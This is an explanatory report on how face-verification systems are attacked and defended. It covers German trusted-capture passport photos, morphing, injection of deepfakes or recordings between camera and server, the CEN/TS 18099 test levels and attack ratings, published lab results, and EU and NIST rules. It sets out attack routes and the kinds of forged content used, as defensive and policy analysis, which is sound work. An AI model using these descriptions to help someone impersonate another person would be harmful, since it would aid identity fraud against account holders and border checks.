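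Such a booth needs presentation attack detection and is a good place for it, because the office chooses the hardware and can include a depth or infra-red sensor, which a bank cannot add to its customers' phones. The most likely attacks in a waiting area also use photographs and screens, which the best detectors in NIST's test almost never missed. The Passport Act allows the ministry to set technical requirements for assessing whether a photograph is authentic, and these could include presentation attack detection. A cheaper precaution is to put the booth where staff can see it.

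A private firm may also install a certified camera connected directly to the office's network, if the office agrees. Under the 2023 draft, the register then records the firm's name and the device's identifier. If someone fools the camera, investigators can trace the photograph to a device, whereas they can trace a studio's upload to a person.

| Place of capture | Who sees the applicant | Main remaining weakness |
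|---|---|---|
| Studio, through the cloud | The photographer | A corrupt photographer or a compromised computer |
| Firm's camera on the office network | Possibly nobody | Artefacts shown to the camera |
| Office's self-service terminal | Possibly nobody | Artefacts shown to the camera |
| Clerk's desk | A clerk | A corrupt clerk |

German law adds the place of capture to the passport register but not to the data in the passport itself, so the passport does not show which of these routes its portrait took. A foreign border agency that skips morph detection for passports with trustworthy portraits therefore has to treat German passports alike, whichever route their portraits took. It should also start treating them as trustworthy from August 2025 rather than May, because German authorities still accepted paper photographs during the transition.

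### Equipment, fees and access

In its 2020 cost estimate, the government allowed for about 9,500 cameras, including 2,000 self-service terminals, in some 6,115 offices. Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that makes the passports, would supply them for 171 million euros over five years. Applicants would cover this amount exactly by paying 6 euros for each picture taken at an office, assuming 57 million documents in five years and half the pictures taken at offices. The government also calculated that applicants would save 22 million euros a year, because the fee is lower than a studio's price.

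Besides losing customers, photographers face smaller costs, which the trade estimated at up to 300 euros per studio for equipment and about 50 cents per upload. They also have little choice of cloud service. Before the rule took effect, the municipality of Auggen advised residents in its *Hinweis zum digitalen Lichtbild ab 1. Mai 2025* that the service run by the photographers' association RingFoto would probably be the only one open to studios. If that service fails, an applicant whose local office has no camera cannot apply.

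Some offices started without a camera. The ministry's transition rule guaranteed a digital picture on the spot only where the authority already had the technology, and the law also makes this option depend on the office's equipment. AKDB, which supplies software to local authorities, also lists a system that uses a digital camera, and the 6-euro fee applies to it too.

The Bundesministerium des Innern reported in its *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (2026), a regulation sent to the Bundesrat in January 2026, that each identity card application now takes offices more work. It named digital photographs as one of several causes, along with posting documents to people's homes and the end of an online service for resetting PINs. It said the new steps had required a lot of staff training at short notice. The same regulation would raise the identity card fee to cover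 offices' costs, so the 6-euro charge is not the full cost of the change.

The rule is hardest on people who cannot leave home. A relative can no longer take the picture with a phone. The ministry defines a photographer as anyone who commercially takes portraits for submission to a passport office. It does not mention premises, so a photographer could presumably visit a care home and upload the picture from there, though a visit will cost more than 10 euros. Otherwise the applicant needs the office to make an exception.

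### What other countries and the standards bodies do

Sweden is stricter than Germany. Its police photograph passport applicants when they come in to apply, which keeps corrupt photographers out of the process but means that every applicant must travel to the police. Germany's rejected first plan would have worked in much the same way.

Britain still lets people who apply online upload a digital photograph, which a friend can take with a phone. For a first passport, someone who knows the applicant has to confirm their identity. That person can spot a stranger's portrait but may miss a morph, because it resembles the applicant, and a dishonest applicant may well choose a dishonest friend. The United States also accepts uploaded photographs for online renewals, a service it opened to the general public in 2024. Uploads make applying easier, but both countries have to rely on detecting morphs,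 which is more promising for renewals than for first passports.

CEN's 2025 guide, which became valid on 15 May 2025, two weeks after the German rule, covers pictures taken to check somebody against an identity document or a traveller database. The final draft, CEN's *Personal identification* (2024), applies to passports, identity cards, Schengen visas, driving licences and residence permits, and to checks at automated gates, at staffed border posts, on mobile devices and in systems that speed passengers through airports. It deals with image quality, authenticity, accessibility, morphing and injected images. A German border officer can use the 2025 guide for the live picture at the gate, but it is of little use to a passport office, because an earlier guide, CEN's *Personal identification* (2021), covers enrolment for passports and identity cards. The 2021 guide sets out the risks of enrolment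 and how to reduce them, for authorities that are buying or designing a system.

The German office's power to order a new picture matches what Ngan and Grother of NIST recommend for suspicious applications. The studio route fits their preference for trusted capture less well, because it extends trust to thousands of private businesses. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* also warns that digital photographs alone will not end morphing. The institute has an interest in this conclusion because it develops morph detectors, but the possibility of a corrupt photographer supports it.

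### Prevention or detection

Trusted capture's main advantage over detection software is that it does not depend on recognising a morph, so it works equally well against ordinary blends and against diffusion morphs that no detector has been trained on. Its weaknesses are cost, coverage and delay.

The German cameras cost about 34 million euros a year on the 2020 estimate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a single-image detector in every office would flag 110,000 of 11 million genuine photographs a year, inconveniencing about 18 honest applicants per office. Reviewing each photograph for ten minutes would take 18,000 hours, or about eleven full-time staff. The government put half a technical post at 52,000 euros a year, so the reviewers would cost a little over a million euros a year, plus the price of the software. Detection is far cheaper than the cameras, but it could miss more than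 60 per cent of morphs made with unfamiliar software.

Whether the extra money is well spent depends on how many morphs there would be without the cameras, which nobody knows. If one document in 10,000 contained a morph, the cameras would prevent up to 5,700 in five years, at 30,000 euros each, about what the Slovenian group's clients paid. At one in a million, the cost would be 3 million euros per morph. Better photographs and lower prices for applicants are benefits in either case.

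The government plans to ask the German states every year whether morphs have been found, and will regard its aim of preventing morphing as achieved if nobody detects one in a document issued under the new rule. This will not show whether the rule works, because an authority that never checks for morphs would also report none. The other aim, fewer unsuitable photographs, is easier to measure because Bundesdruckerei receives every picture.

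Existing documents delay the rule's benefit. German passports are valid for up to ten years, so the last ones with applicants' own photographs will expire in 2035. If all documents lasted ten years and offices issued the same number each year, about 84 per cent of those valid in December 2026 would predate the rule, as would half of those valid in May 2030. Children's passports last six years, which shortens the wait a little. By contrast, a detector at a border gate examines old and new passports, including foreign ones, as soon as it is switched on.

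A smuggler who cannot get a morph into a German passport can try an office elsewhere in Europe that still accepts printed photographs, and the holder of the resulting passport can travel to Germany. Until other countries change their rules too, trusted capture will do less to protect Germany's border than its passports.

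## The European standard for testing against injected images

A bank that opens accounts by phone has less control over the picture than a German passport office, because the customer controls the phone, its camera and its software. Instead of holding something up to the lens, a fraudulent customer can feed the bank's software a video that the phone's camera never took, which is called an injection attack. The Council of Europe's guidelines do not name this threat, but their clause on evolving threats is wide enough to include it.

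A product can stop every print, screen and mask in a presentation-attack test and still accept an injected video. For example, a fraudster might inject a recording of the victim's own selfie check, made on another day with another camera. The recording shows real skin and natural shading, with no paper edge or screen pattern, so the detector correctly finds a live face.

The market analyst Alan Goode sees injection partly as fraudsters' response to effective presentation attack detection, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*. His view is consistent with NIST's 2023 results for photographs and screens.

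### Between the sensor and the server

Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium identifies three points where an attacker can replace a selfie, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). Before the picture reaches the app, other software or hardware can stand in for the phone's camera. Inside the phone, altered software can swap the picture after a real camera has taken it. Between the app and the remote service, someone who controls the connection can substitute another file.

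Ordinary encryption is of limited help against injected images because it protects users from outsiders. In an injection attack, the user is the attacker and holds one end of the encrypted connection.

ISO and IEC are basing an international standard on CEN's specification. According to the international standard's first version (April 2025), computers are easier to attack than phones, which usually require deeper control of the device and more skill. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove says most attacks target Android phones, though Apple's are vulnerable too. He also found that suppliers disagree about how much of the process they should protect. Some disclaim responsibility once their app has processed the picture, so a bank with two suppliers could find that neither protects the link between their systems.

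### What the attacker feeds in

How an attacker delivers an image is separate from whether the image is genuine. A deepfake is a picture or video in which AI software has created or altered a face. An attacker can inject one into a service or show it on a tablet in front of the camera. An injected video may also be genuine, such as one of a person filmed without their knowledge.

| Content | What it offers the attacker |
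|---|---|
| Recording of the victim | A genuine face, but only the movements already recorded |
| Deepfake prepared in advance | The victim's face with chosen movements, and time to remove flaws |
| Live face swap | The victim's face following the attacker's own movements |
| Morph | An account that two people can use |
| Generated face | A face for an invented identity |

A bank that enrols a customer from an injected morph has the same problem as a passport office that accepts one by post.

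The content must also resemble the victim closely enough for the recogniser to match them. Stephanie Schuckers, who directs the American research centre CITeR, described two face-swapping apps that her laboratory had tried. One produced video that matched the target in every frame. The other produced video that looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the person's movements, and none of its frames matched. She also found that most of the deepfakes in the public collections used to train detectors did not match the person they were meant to show, so a recogniser would probably have rejected them even without a detector.

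ISO and IEC have begun a separate project on the content of the images, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, with its own methods for testing and reporting. A buyer may therefore eventually see three certificates, covering attacks at the camera, injection and deepfakes.

### Defences by principle

A service can check that a phone is genuine, usually by having the phone use a secret key held in its hardware to sign a statement that the operating system and app are unaltered. This check does not necessarily cover the camera. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider proof from the camera's own software technically possible. They do not expect it to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in sensors are unprotected. A bank that required such proof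 today would turn away many honest customers with ordinary laptops.

Signed capture applies the same idea to each picture. The camera or app signs the picture, and the server rejects any file whose signature does not match. As with the uploads from German photo studios, this fails if someone swaps the picture before signing. Signing close to the sensor leaves fewer opportunities to do so.

Challenges such as a head turn also work against injected recordings if they are unpredictable. Five prompts can appear in 120 orders, so if the server picks one at random, a fraudster with a single prepared video has a 1 in 120 chance of matching it. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 8 per cent, so the server must also limit retries. The ISO/IEC drafters suggest more than 100 possible sequences.

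ANSSI and BSI (2023), the French and German cybersecurity agencies, recommend random challenges because they help to expose glitches in a manipulated video. Software that alters a face live has no time to correct its mistakes. The main objection to random challenges is that a live face swap can follow any sequence, so they are most useful together with software that looks for glitches.

Schuckers described a test that is harder for live deepfakes to pass. The phone's screen shows a random series of shapes, and the software checks that their reflections appear in the user's eyes in the same order. A deepfake would have to draw each reflection in real time without knowing which shape comes next. The method needs a picture sharp enough to show the reflections, which a cheap webcam may not provide.

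These checks offer little protection if the phone judges the result, because its user could alter it, so the server has to choose the challenge and assess the answer. Filip Stiglic of Innovatrics, a company that sells such defences, says in Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* that its server weighs signals from the device, the image and the session together. Its software also compares the phone's sensor readings with the pixels in the picture. In a hand-held selfie, for instance, the background should shift when the motion sensor registers a tremor, whereas in an injected recording it would shift at the wrong moments.

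In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez, marketing chief of the identity company Verifyo, argues for replacing camera evidence with credentials signed by an issuer. A service would then check a signature instead of judging a face, which removes deepfakes from that transaction. However, the signature shows only that the credential is genuine, and somebody still has to establish that its owner is holding the phone.

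### What a laboratory does under CEN/TS 18099

CEN published its specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It covers injected faces, voices, fingerprints and other biometric data, at enrolment and at verification. Its test method is easiest to follow in ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), the proposal for an international version that the French standards body AFNOR submitted in October 2024. The proposal's clauses correspond closely to CEN's.

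An evaluation starts from a document called the security target, which describes the product, what it protects and the attacks it should withstand. The laboratory checks the list of attacks and must also try others. Testers first use the simplest content to find a working injection route, then move on to more elaborate material. They must repeat any successful attack at least once.

Unlike in a presentation-attack test, a single repeatable attack can fail the product, so the testers' skill matters more than the number of attempts.

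| Level | Kinds of content | Routes | Time | Attacks the product must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None tried | None tried | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | Rated below 20 |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Rated below 40 |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | All practical attacks |

The Basic level is little more than a declaration that the product meets minimum technical requirements. A buyer who sees "tested to CEN/TS 18099" would need to ask which level was used.

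### How an attack gets its rating

Testers rate each successful attack by adding marks for seven kinds of difficulty. They mark each kind twice, once for the effort of devising the attack and once for the effort of repeating it under real conditions. Here are two hypothetical attacks, marked with the weights in the proposal.

| Difficulty | Simple attack | Demanding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week, then under an hour: 3 + 0 | Up to 25 working days, then up to a day: 6 + 3 |
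| Expertise | Some skill: 2 + 2 | One expert: 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 + 2 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 2 + 4 |
| Access to the product | Easy: 0 | Moderate: 2 + 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Easy: 0 | Easy: 0 |
| Supervision | None: 0 | A remote operator watches: 2 + 3 |
| Total | 7 | 37 |

Obtaining a face earns no marks because anyone can find photographs on social networks. Both attacks rate below 40, so either would make a product fail at the Substantial level. If the more demanding attack required experts in two unrelated fields, its marks for expertise would rise from 9 to 13 and its total to 41. The product would then pass at Substantial, and the laboratory would record the vulnerability as a residual risk. Operators should ask for the list of residual risks, because a product can pass even if an attack succeeded.

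Attack ratings also fall over time. If new software lets one expert do the work of two, the attack's rating drops from 41 to 37 and the product no longer meets the level it passed. Allgrove sells these tests, but the arithmetic supports his recommendation to repeat them regularly.

The product must also accept genuine users. To test this, the laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions and compares the false-alarm rate with the figure in the security target. The recommended ceiling is 15 per cent, three times the 5 per cent limit in the 2025 DHS rally.

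### What the specification leaves out

CEN leaves attacks presented to the camera to ISO/IEC 30107. A laboratory may count a presentation attack detector as a defence against injected content, but it does not test that detector with masks or prints. The ISO/IEC drafters strongly recommend a separate test under 30107-3 for complete systems. An operator that enrols customers by phone needs both tests, because a product that protects only the data path would still admit someone with a good mask.

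The specification also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic hardware. This gap matters because device proofs and signed capture depend on such hardware. Testers can try to bypass these protections, but they do not examine how well the manufacturer built them.

Photographs of identity documents also seem to fall outside the definition, which concerns the replacement of a biometric sample. Remote checks usually ask for a picture of a passport or identity card too, and Allgrove says fraudsters inject false documents at that step. A service could therefore verify that a selfie is genuine but compare it with a portrait the fraudster had supplied.

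### A published evaluation

The Australian laboratory BixeLab tested how well web capture software from Idemia Public Security, whose presentation attack detector passed the DHS rally, resists injection attacks. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* gives the results, which Idemia announced in October 2026. BixeLab tested the software at the Substantial level on Android and macOS devices, using ten kinds of content that included deepfakes, recordings and morphs. No attack succeeded, and the software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine transactions (0.67 per cent).

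Two errors in 300 genuine transactions are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. The evidence on attacks is also weaker than the total of 900 attempts suggests. If that total includes the genuine transactions, there were 600 attacks, or 60 of each kind if BixeLab divided them evenly. Content that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would still fail all 60 times in about one test in 20. The test used ten kinds of content, the minimum for the level. The result applies to version 3.38 and does not cover iPhones or Windows computers.

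In its *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) on an earlier test for the American company FaceTec, BixeLab reports that all 48 injection attempts failed across four kinds of content, with one error in 50 genuine presentations. The user passed on a retry, so BixeLab also gives an error rate of zero per user. BixeLab explains that the result is not accredited because NVLAP, the American accreditation programme, does not accredit tests to CEN/TS 18099. Switzerland's accreditation service has since approved a KPMG laboratory in Zurich for such tests, according to Biometric Update's *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*.

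A product can pass at a higher level with less testing against deepfakes. Ingenium spent 40 days testing a product from the British company iProov and found no route for injecting images, according to Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*. That is strong evidence that the product protects its data path. But a laboratory that finds no route does not have to test any injected content, so the High rating alone does not show whether the software would recognise a deepfake if someone later found a route.

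As in the DHS rally, developers decide whether to make their results public. As of October 2026, fewer than a dozen companies had announced independent tests, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how many failed.

### The international successor

AFNOR's proposal became ISO/IEC 25456 after a ballot that closed in December 2024. AFNOR nominated Kévin Carta as project leader. He directs CLR Labs, a French laboratory that already sells tests against the European specification, so he has both relevant experience and an interest in the outcome. ISO set up a joint group of biometrics and information-security specialists because injection concerns both fields.

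The first working draft went out for comment in April 2025, and the comment period on a working draft had closed by June 2026, according to ISO's project page. Committee and public drafts were still to follow. AFNOR had planned publication for July 2027, but in February 2026 Allgrove expected the standard to take almost two more years, which would mean early 2028.

The international text will probably keep the European system of weights and levels. The participants are also discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try, which would make results easier to compare between laboratories. At present, two laboratories can each choose two routes for a Substantial test and have none in common.

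The European text is provisional. CEN approved it for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard. Slovakia's standards office accepted comments until November 2026. If ISO/IEC 25456 is delayed until 2028, CEN will probably have to extend the European text to avoid a gap between the two.

### How often injection happens

Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) forecasts 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028. It also forecasts that services will run over 4 billion checks a year, a figure that Biometric Update, in its report on the ISO work, mistook for the number of attacks. The guide profiles six companies that sell defences against them.

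The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If each of the 301 million attempts targeted a different one of the 4 billion checks, about one check in 13 would face an attack. Some attempts will hit services that run no checks, and one fraudster may make hundreds of attempts. The 301 million figure is not a count of frauds or fraudsters, let alone victims.

According to Mendez, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, claims that injection attacks were about five times as frequent as presentation attacks in 2022. A ratio like this depends on who counted, because a service that detects injections well but masks poorly would record more injections even if both types of attack were equally common.

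Police and court cases show that the threat is real but give little indication of its size. In the clearest case, police in Murcia, Spain, arrested a man who had altered his face in real time to obtain electronic signature certificates. According to OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), a machine-generated summary of press reports, he had tried 38 times under more than 30 identities and was caught after the software briefly failed and showed his own face. This failure suggests that software was altering the video between the camera and the service, which is injection.

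A court in Changsha, China, sent a student to prison for using AI-generated face videos to pass payment platforms' checks, which led to thefts of over 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 such videos, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). It is unclear from either summary whether the fraudsters injected the videos or played them to a camera. If the Qingdao network had injected every video once in a single year, that would be about 0.04 per cent of the attempts forecast for 2026.

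In a Vietnamese case, as in the Slovenian passport scheme, the owners of the faces took part. Police arrested 14 people for allegedly laundering about 38 million dollars with generated face scans, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M*. The gang had hired local people to open accounts in their own names and supply a 30-second video. The faces belonged to the registered account holders, so a match by a facial recogniser would have been correct.

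No police force, court or financial regulator appears to publish a count of injection attacks. Banks have the best data for one, because they can trace a confirmed fraud back to the customer's enrolment session. A regulator could ask them how many of those sessions show signs of a replaced picture, and how many have too little recorded data to tell.

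## European and American rules that require defences

Vendors mostly choose whether to have their products tested against presentation and injection attacks, and the public rarely hears about the failures. Some rules, however, require testing. The EU regulates high-risk AI systems and companies that certify people's identities online, while the United States sets requirements for identity checks on people who use government services. The rules apply to different organisations and set different standards for an adequate defence, but all of them give morphs less weight than the Council of Europe did in 2021.

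### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its main technical duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or sell them under their own name. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Robustness concerns errors and faults that arise without an attacker, such as those caused by a badly lit image of a face, while cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what the system does. The article lists some attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate, such as tampering with training data or feeding a model inputs designed to make it err.

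Presentation attacks and morphs are not on the list, and they fit its categories awkwardly. Engineers usually take "inputs designed to make a model err" to mean pictures with small, calculated changes that cause errors. A printed photograph has no such changes. The recogniser correctly finds that the print resembles the victim, and the error is treating that resemblance as proof that the victim is there. But the person holding up the print still exploits a weakness to change the outcome, so the general duty should cover this attack, and the same reasoning applies to a morph. A regulator could defend this reading, but companies have to work it out for themselves, although the Council of Europe's committee named both attacks.

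Article 15 also sets no error limit, because what is "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but they are late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives this delay as one reason for amending the Act.

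The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and border control, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. AI systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that buys a high-risk recogniser in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 15 applies.

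National authorities will enforce the Act and can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Member states may also provide for warnings and other measures. For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider does its own assessment before selling the system, although remote identification can require an outside assessor.

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to secure them, whereas the Council of Europe's guidelines left this to contracts. A small airport buying such a system would therefore not need the bargaining power to demand a secure one.

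### Where the high-risk list stops

Most of the systems that impostors attack are not high-risk. *Annex I*, a copy of the Annex III list published by the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch, lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems used solely to confirm a claimed identity. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account as examples outside the high-risk category. A camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance is also outside it, because people actively step in front of the camera, which means the identification is not "remote".

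A bank therefore does not breach Article 15 if it accepts a photograph or an injected video as its customer's face, and neither does the supplier of its software. Article 15 does apply to software that searches security camera images for a burglary suspect, where an attacker would want to avoid recognition.

The reason for the exclusion is that the high-risk list largely concerns harm that AI systems do to the people they are used on, and someone who unlocks their own phone knows about the check and benefits from it. That justifies lighter duties on surveillance and perhaps on bias, but it is a poor reason to omit security, since attackers gain most from impersonation where a match gives access to an account or lets them cross a border. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, has published a related objection that verification at borders also risks discriminatory treatment, although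 the Act considers it of limited risk.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classifies software that detects morphed documents as high-risk when it is a step in examining an application for a visa, a residence permit or international protection. But under the separate heading of recognising people at borders, it lists the same kind of software as out of scope, because the Act makes an exception for verifying travel documents.

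| Use of the software | Likely attack | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank | Presentation or injection | No |
| Detecting morphs while examining a visa application | Morph | Yes |
| Detecting morphs while checking travel documents at a border | Morph | No, under the heading on recognising people |
| Live recognition at a border against connected databases | Disguise | Yes |
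| Searching a security-camera picture against a police database | Disguise | Yes |

An automated passport gate falls between these examples. It verifies a person by comparing the traveller's face with the portrait in the passport's chip, but the same comparison checks that the passport belongs to its holder. In the Commission's in-scope example, camera pictures are compared with templates in connected systems and produce "identity hits". A gate that compares the face only with the chip is therefore probably outside the category, and one that also searches a watch list is probably inside it. Gate makers need a clearer answer, because the gate's face check is what a morphed passport is meant to deceive.

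The list does not seem to include passport offices that examine the portraits of their country's citizens. Its migration heading concerns people who want to enter or stay in a country, not citizens renewing their passports.

The distinction affects buyers. Providers of high-risk systems must declare the accuracy of their products in the instructions for use, so a supplier selling a morph detector to a consulate will have to disclose figures that it can withhold from a passport office. Suppliers are unlikely to build two versions of a detector, however, and a passport office could ask to see the consulate's instructions.

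### Remote identity checks under eIDAS

The EU's rules on electronic identity, known as eIDAS, are narrower than the AI Act but much more specific about attacks. They cover qualified trust service providers, companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal effect as handwritten ones. Anyone who obtains such a certificate in another person's name can sign contracts as that person. The man arrested in Murcia sought such certificates.

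An amendment to eIDAS requires these providers to verify identities remotely with a high level of confidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), also known as TS 119 461, the reference specification for how to do this. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications. Identity proofing means establishing who an applicant is before issuing anything.

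When an applicant proves their identity remotely with a document, the provider has to record a video of their face. A photograph taken earlier, or a finished video sent in by the applicant, will not do. ETSI then requires defences against several kinds of attack:

- The provider must use presentation attack detection to ensure that a live person is in front of the camera.
- It must look for faces that software has generated or manipulated.
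- It must prevent and detect injected video, whether the applicant or an outsider injects it.
- It must compare the faces and make the decision on equipment under its own control, not on the applicant's phone.
- It must limit the number of attempts, although ETSI leaves the limit to the provider.

Accredited laboratories have to test the defences against presentation and injection attacks by the end of 2026 and at least every second year after that. Injection tests follow the European specification CEN/TS 18099. Its Substantial level is enough for what ETSI calls Baseline proofing, but its High level is necessary for Extended proofing, which qualified certificates need under the amended rules. For presentation attacks, ETSI refers to the security evaluation standard ISO/IEC 19989-3.

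The injection test seems to leave out pictures of identity documents, but ETSI TS 119 461 requires a provider to protect the video of the passport or identity card as well as the video of the face. The Commission added that an accredited laboratory or a national authority must test these document checks too, by 19 August 2027 and every two years after that.

ETSI sets no maximum missed-attack rate, explaining that industry best practice can improve considerably even in the short term. Each provider publishes or records its own goals for missed attacks and false alarms in its practice statement, the document that describes how the provider operates. The goals must be at least as strict as industry best practice and kept up to date. Test results "shall" meet the goal for missed attacks but only "should" meet the one for false alarms. A provider can therefore comply even if it turns away more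 honest applicants than its goal allows, although ETSI notes that user-friendliness can indirectly affect security.

ETSI's rules are weaker on morphs, recommending but not requiring that face comparison include a way to detect them. ETSI does explain the danger, and notes that some countries let applicants bring their own photographs. Remote proofing is a good setting for differential detection because the provider has both the portrait from the document and a fresh video of the applicant, which can be trusted if the provider's other defences work. However, even leading detectors still miss many morphs, and ETSI had no published international method for testing morph detection in February 2025. ISO/IEC published one that August, which removes one obstacle to making detection a requirement.

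Companies that already had qualified status could use the older identification methods until 21 May 2026. The Commission's regulation, which requires providers to follow ETSI's text, applies from 19 August 2027. Between those dates, providers must achieve a high level of confidence and have an independent assessor confirm it, but they have more freedom to choose how they achieve it. ETSI's own deadline at the end of 2026 affects any provider that claims to follow the specification.

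The same tests are starting to affect ordinary citizens through the EU's digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official credentials. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) sets standards for enrolling users remotely. Users whose electronic identity has only "substantial" assurance can reach the "high" level a wallet needs by going through extra checks. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that these checks include injection defences certified at the High level.

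If a provider fails, the assessor cannot confirm its method, and the provider may not use that method to issue qualified certificates. The supervisory authority can also withdraw the provider's qualified status. Assessors may not all fail the same providers, however. ANSSI and BSI consider video-based proofing potentially vulnerable to attacks ranging from crude to highly specialised. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* quotes their complaint that the current wording "leave[s] room for interpretation during audits or evaluations". For example, one provider could set a goal of 2 per cent for missed attacks and another 5 per cent, both citing best practice, and their auditors could accept both.

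### NIST's limits for American government services

NIST, by contrast, published numbers in the fourth edition of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, issued in August 2025. The volume on identity proofing (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for credential service providers, the organisations that check who an applicant is and then issue a login.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), a draft of the same edition, explains that the guidelines cover people who deal with government information systems online. They therefore concern federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. A private bank can follow them voluntarily or because a contract requires it, but NIST does not regulate banks.

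Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a provider that collects and compares faces remotely must keep its impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7 per cent in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. This rate measures how often attacks get past both the detector and the recogniser. If the detector misses 10 per cent of masks and the recogniser matches 60 per cent of the missed masks, the system accepts 6 per cent of attacks and passes. If better masks raise the share that match to 80 per cent, the system accepts 8 per cent and fails, even though the detector still misses 10 per cent.

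A system's IAPAR therefore cannot exceed its detector's missed-attack rate on the same attacks. Based on their results in the 2025 DHS rally, Paravision's passive system and Idemia's active one would have met NIST's limit with any recogniser. A detector that missed 14 per cent of attacks could meet the limit only if the recogniser stopped at least half of those attacks.

The limit applies to each attempt, and an attacker may get several. At a 7 per cent success rate, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. The limit is therefore reassuring only if the provider also restricts retries or detects repeated failures.

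NIST also limits the recogniser's ordinary errors to a false match rate of one in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of one in 100. NIST uses the same false match rate in its morph tests, where even accurate recognisers matched many morphs with both contributors. A provider can therefore meet every numerical limit on face comparison and still accept many morphed passports. NIST's requirements for biometrics do not mention morphs. Under a separate rule, providers must analyse submitted images for signs of manipulation, but a photograph of a genuine passport that contains a morph has not itself been manipulated.

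Performance for any demographic group may be at most 25 per cent worse than for the whole population. If the recogniser wrongly rejects 0.6 per cent of all users, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75 per cent of any group, such as the oldest users. Providers must also have independent bodies test their attack detectors periodically, including across demographic groups. But NIST's examples concern face comparison, and NIST sets no limit on an attack detector's false alarms. This matters because active detectors in the 2024 DHS test wrongly flagged older users more than twice as often as younger ones.

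NIST requires defences against injected images but sets no limit on their error rate. Providers must use technical controls that raise confidence that the images come from a real camera, such as checking for software that imitates one, and must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. They should also authenticate the camera or have the device prove its integrity. They must test their analysis software against available forgeries and record how many it misses. A provider whose software misses 40 per cent of forged videos could still comply if it records the figure and shows it to agencies that ask.

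Under separate rules for video calls, staff must be trained to spot signs of manipulated video, such as delays or inconsistent skin tone. They must also ask applicants to perform random actions, such as moving an object between the camera and their face. This is the unpredictable challenge that ANSSI and BSI recommend, but a member of staff issues it instead of software.

NIST goes further than the European rules by making the results of biometric tests public, at least in summary, but its consequences for failure are softer. A provider may depart from the requirements and compensate with other fraud controls, but it must document the deviation, and the agency relying on its service must review and record it. The agency therefore decides whether to accept a weaker defence, and an auditor or a member of Congress could later ask to see the record. Applicants who fail a fraud check should be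 able to turn to a trusted referee, a person trained to help them prove their identity another way.

### Certification and advice

A rule without legal force can still have effect if buyers insist on it. The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric components such as the face recognition in phones. To get the certificate, a vendor must have its product tested by a laboratory the alliance has accredited, and the product must stay within fixed limits for false matches, false rejections and successful impostor attacks. Unlike the ISO/IEC testing standard, the scheme sets a pass mark, so the laboratory and its customer do not choose one themselves.

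The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary and depends on buyers demanding certificates. A vendor that fails can try again or sell the product without a certificate. Vendors may also skip the evaluation of demographic differences, which NIST's guidelines require of providers. A bank can make certification mandatory for bidders by requiring it in its tender.

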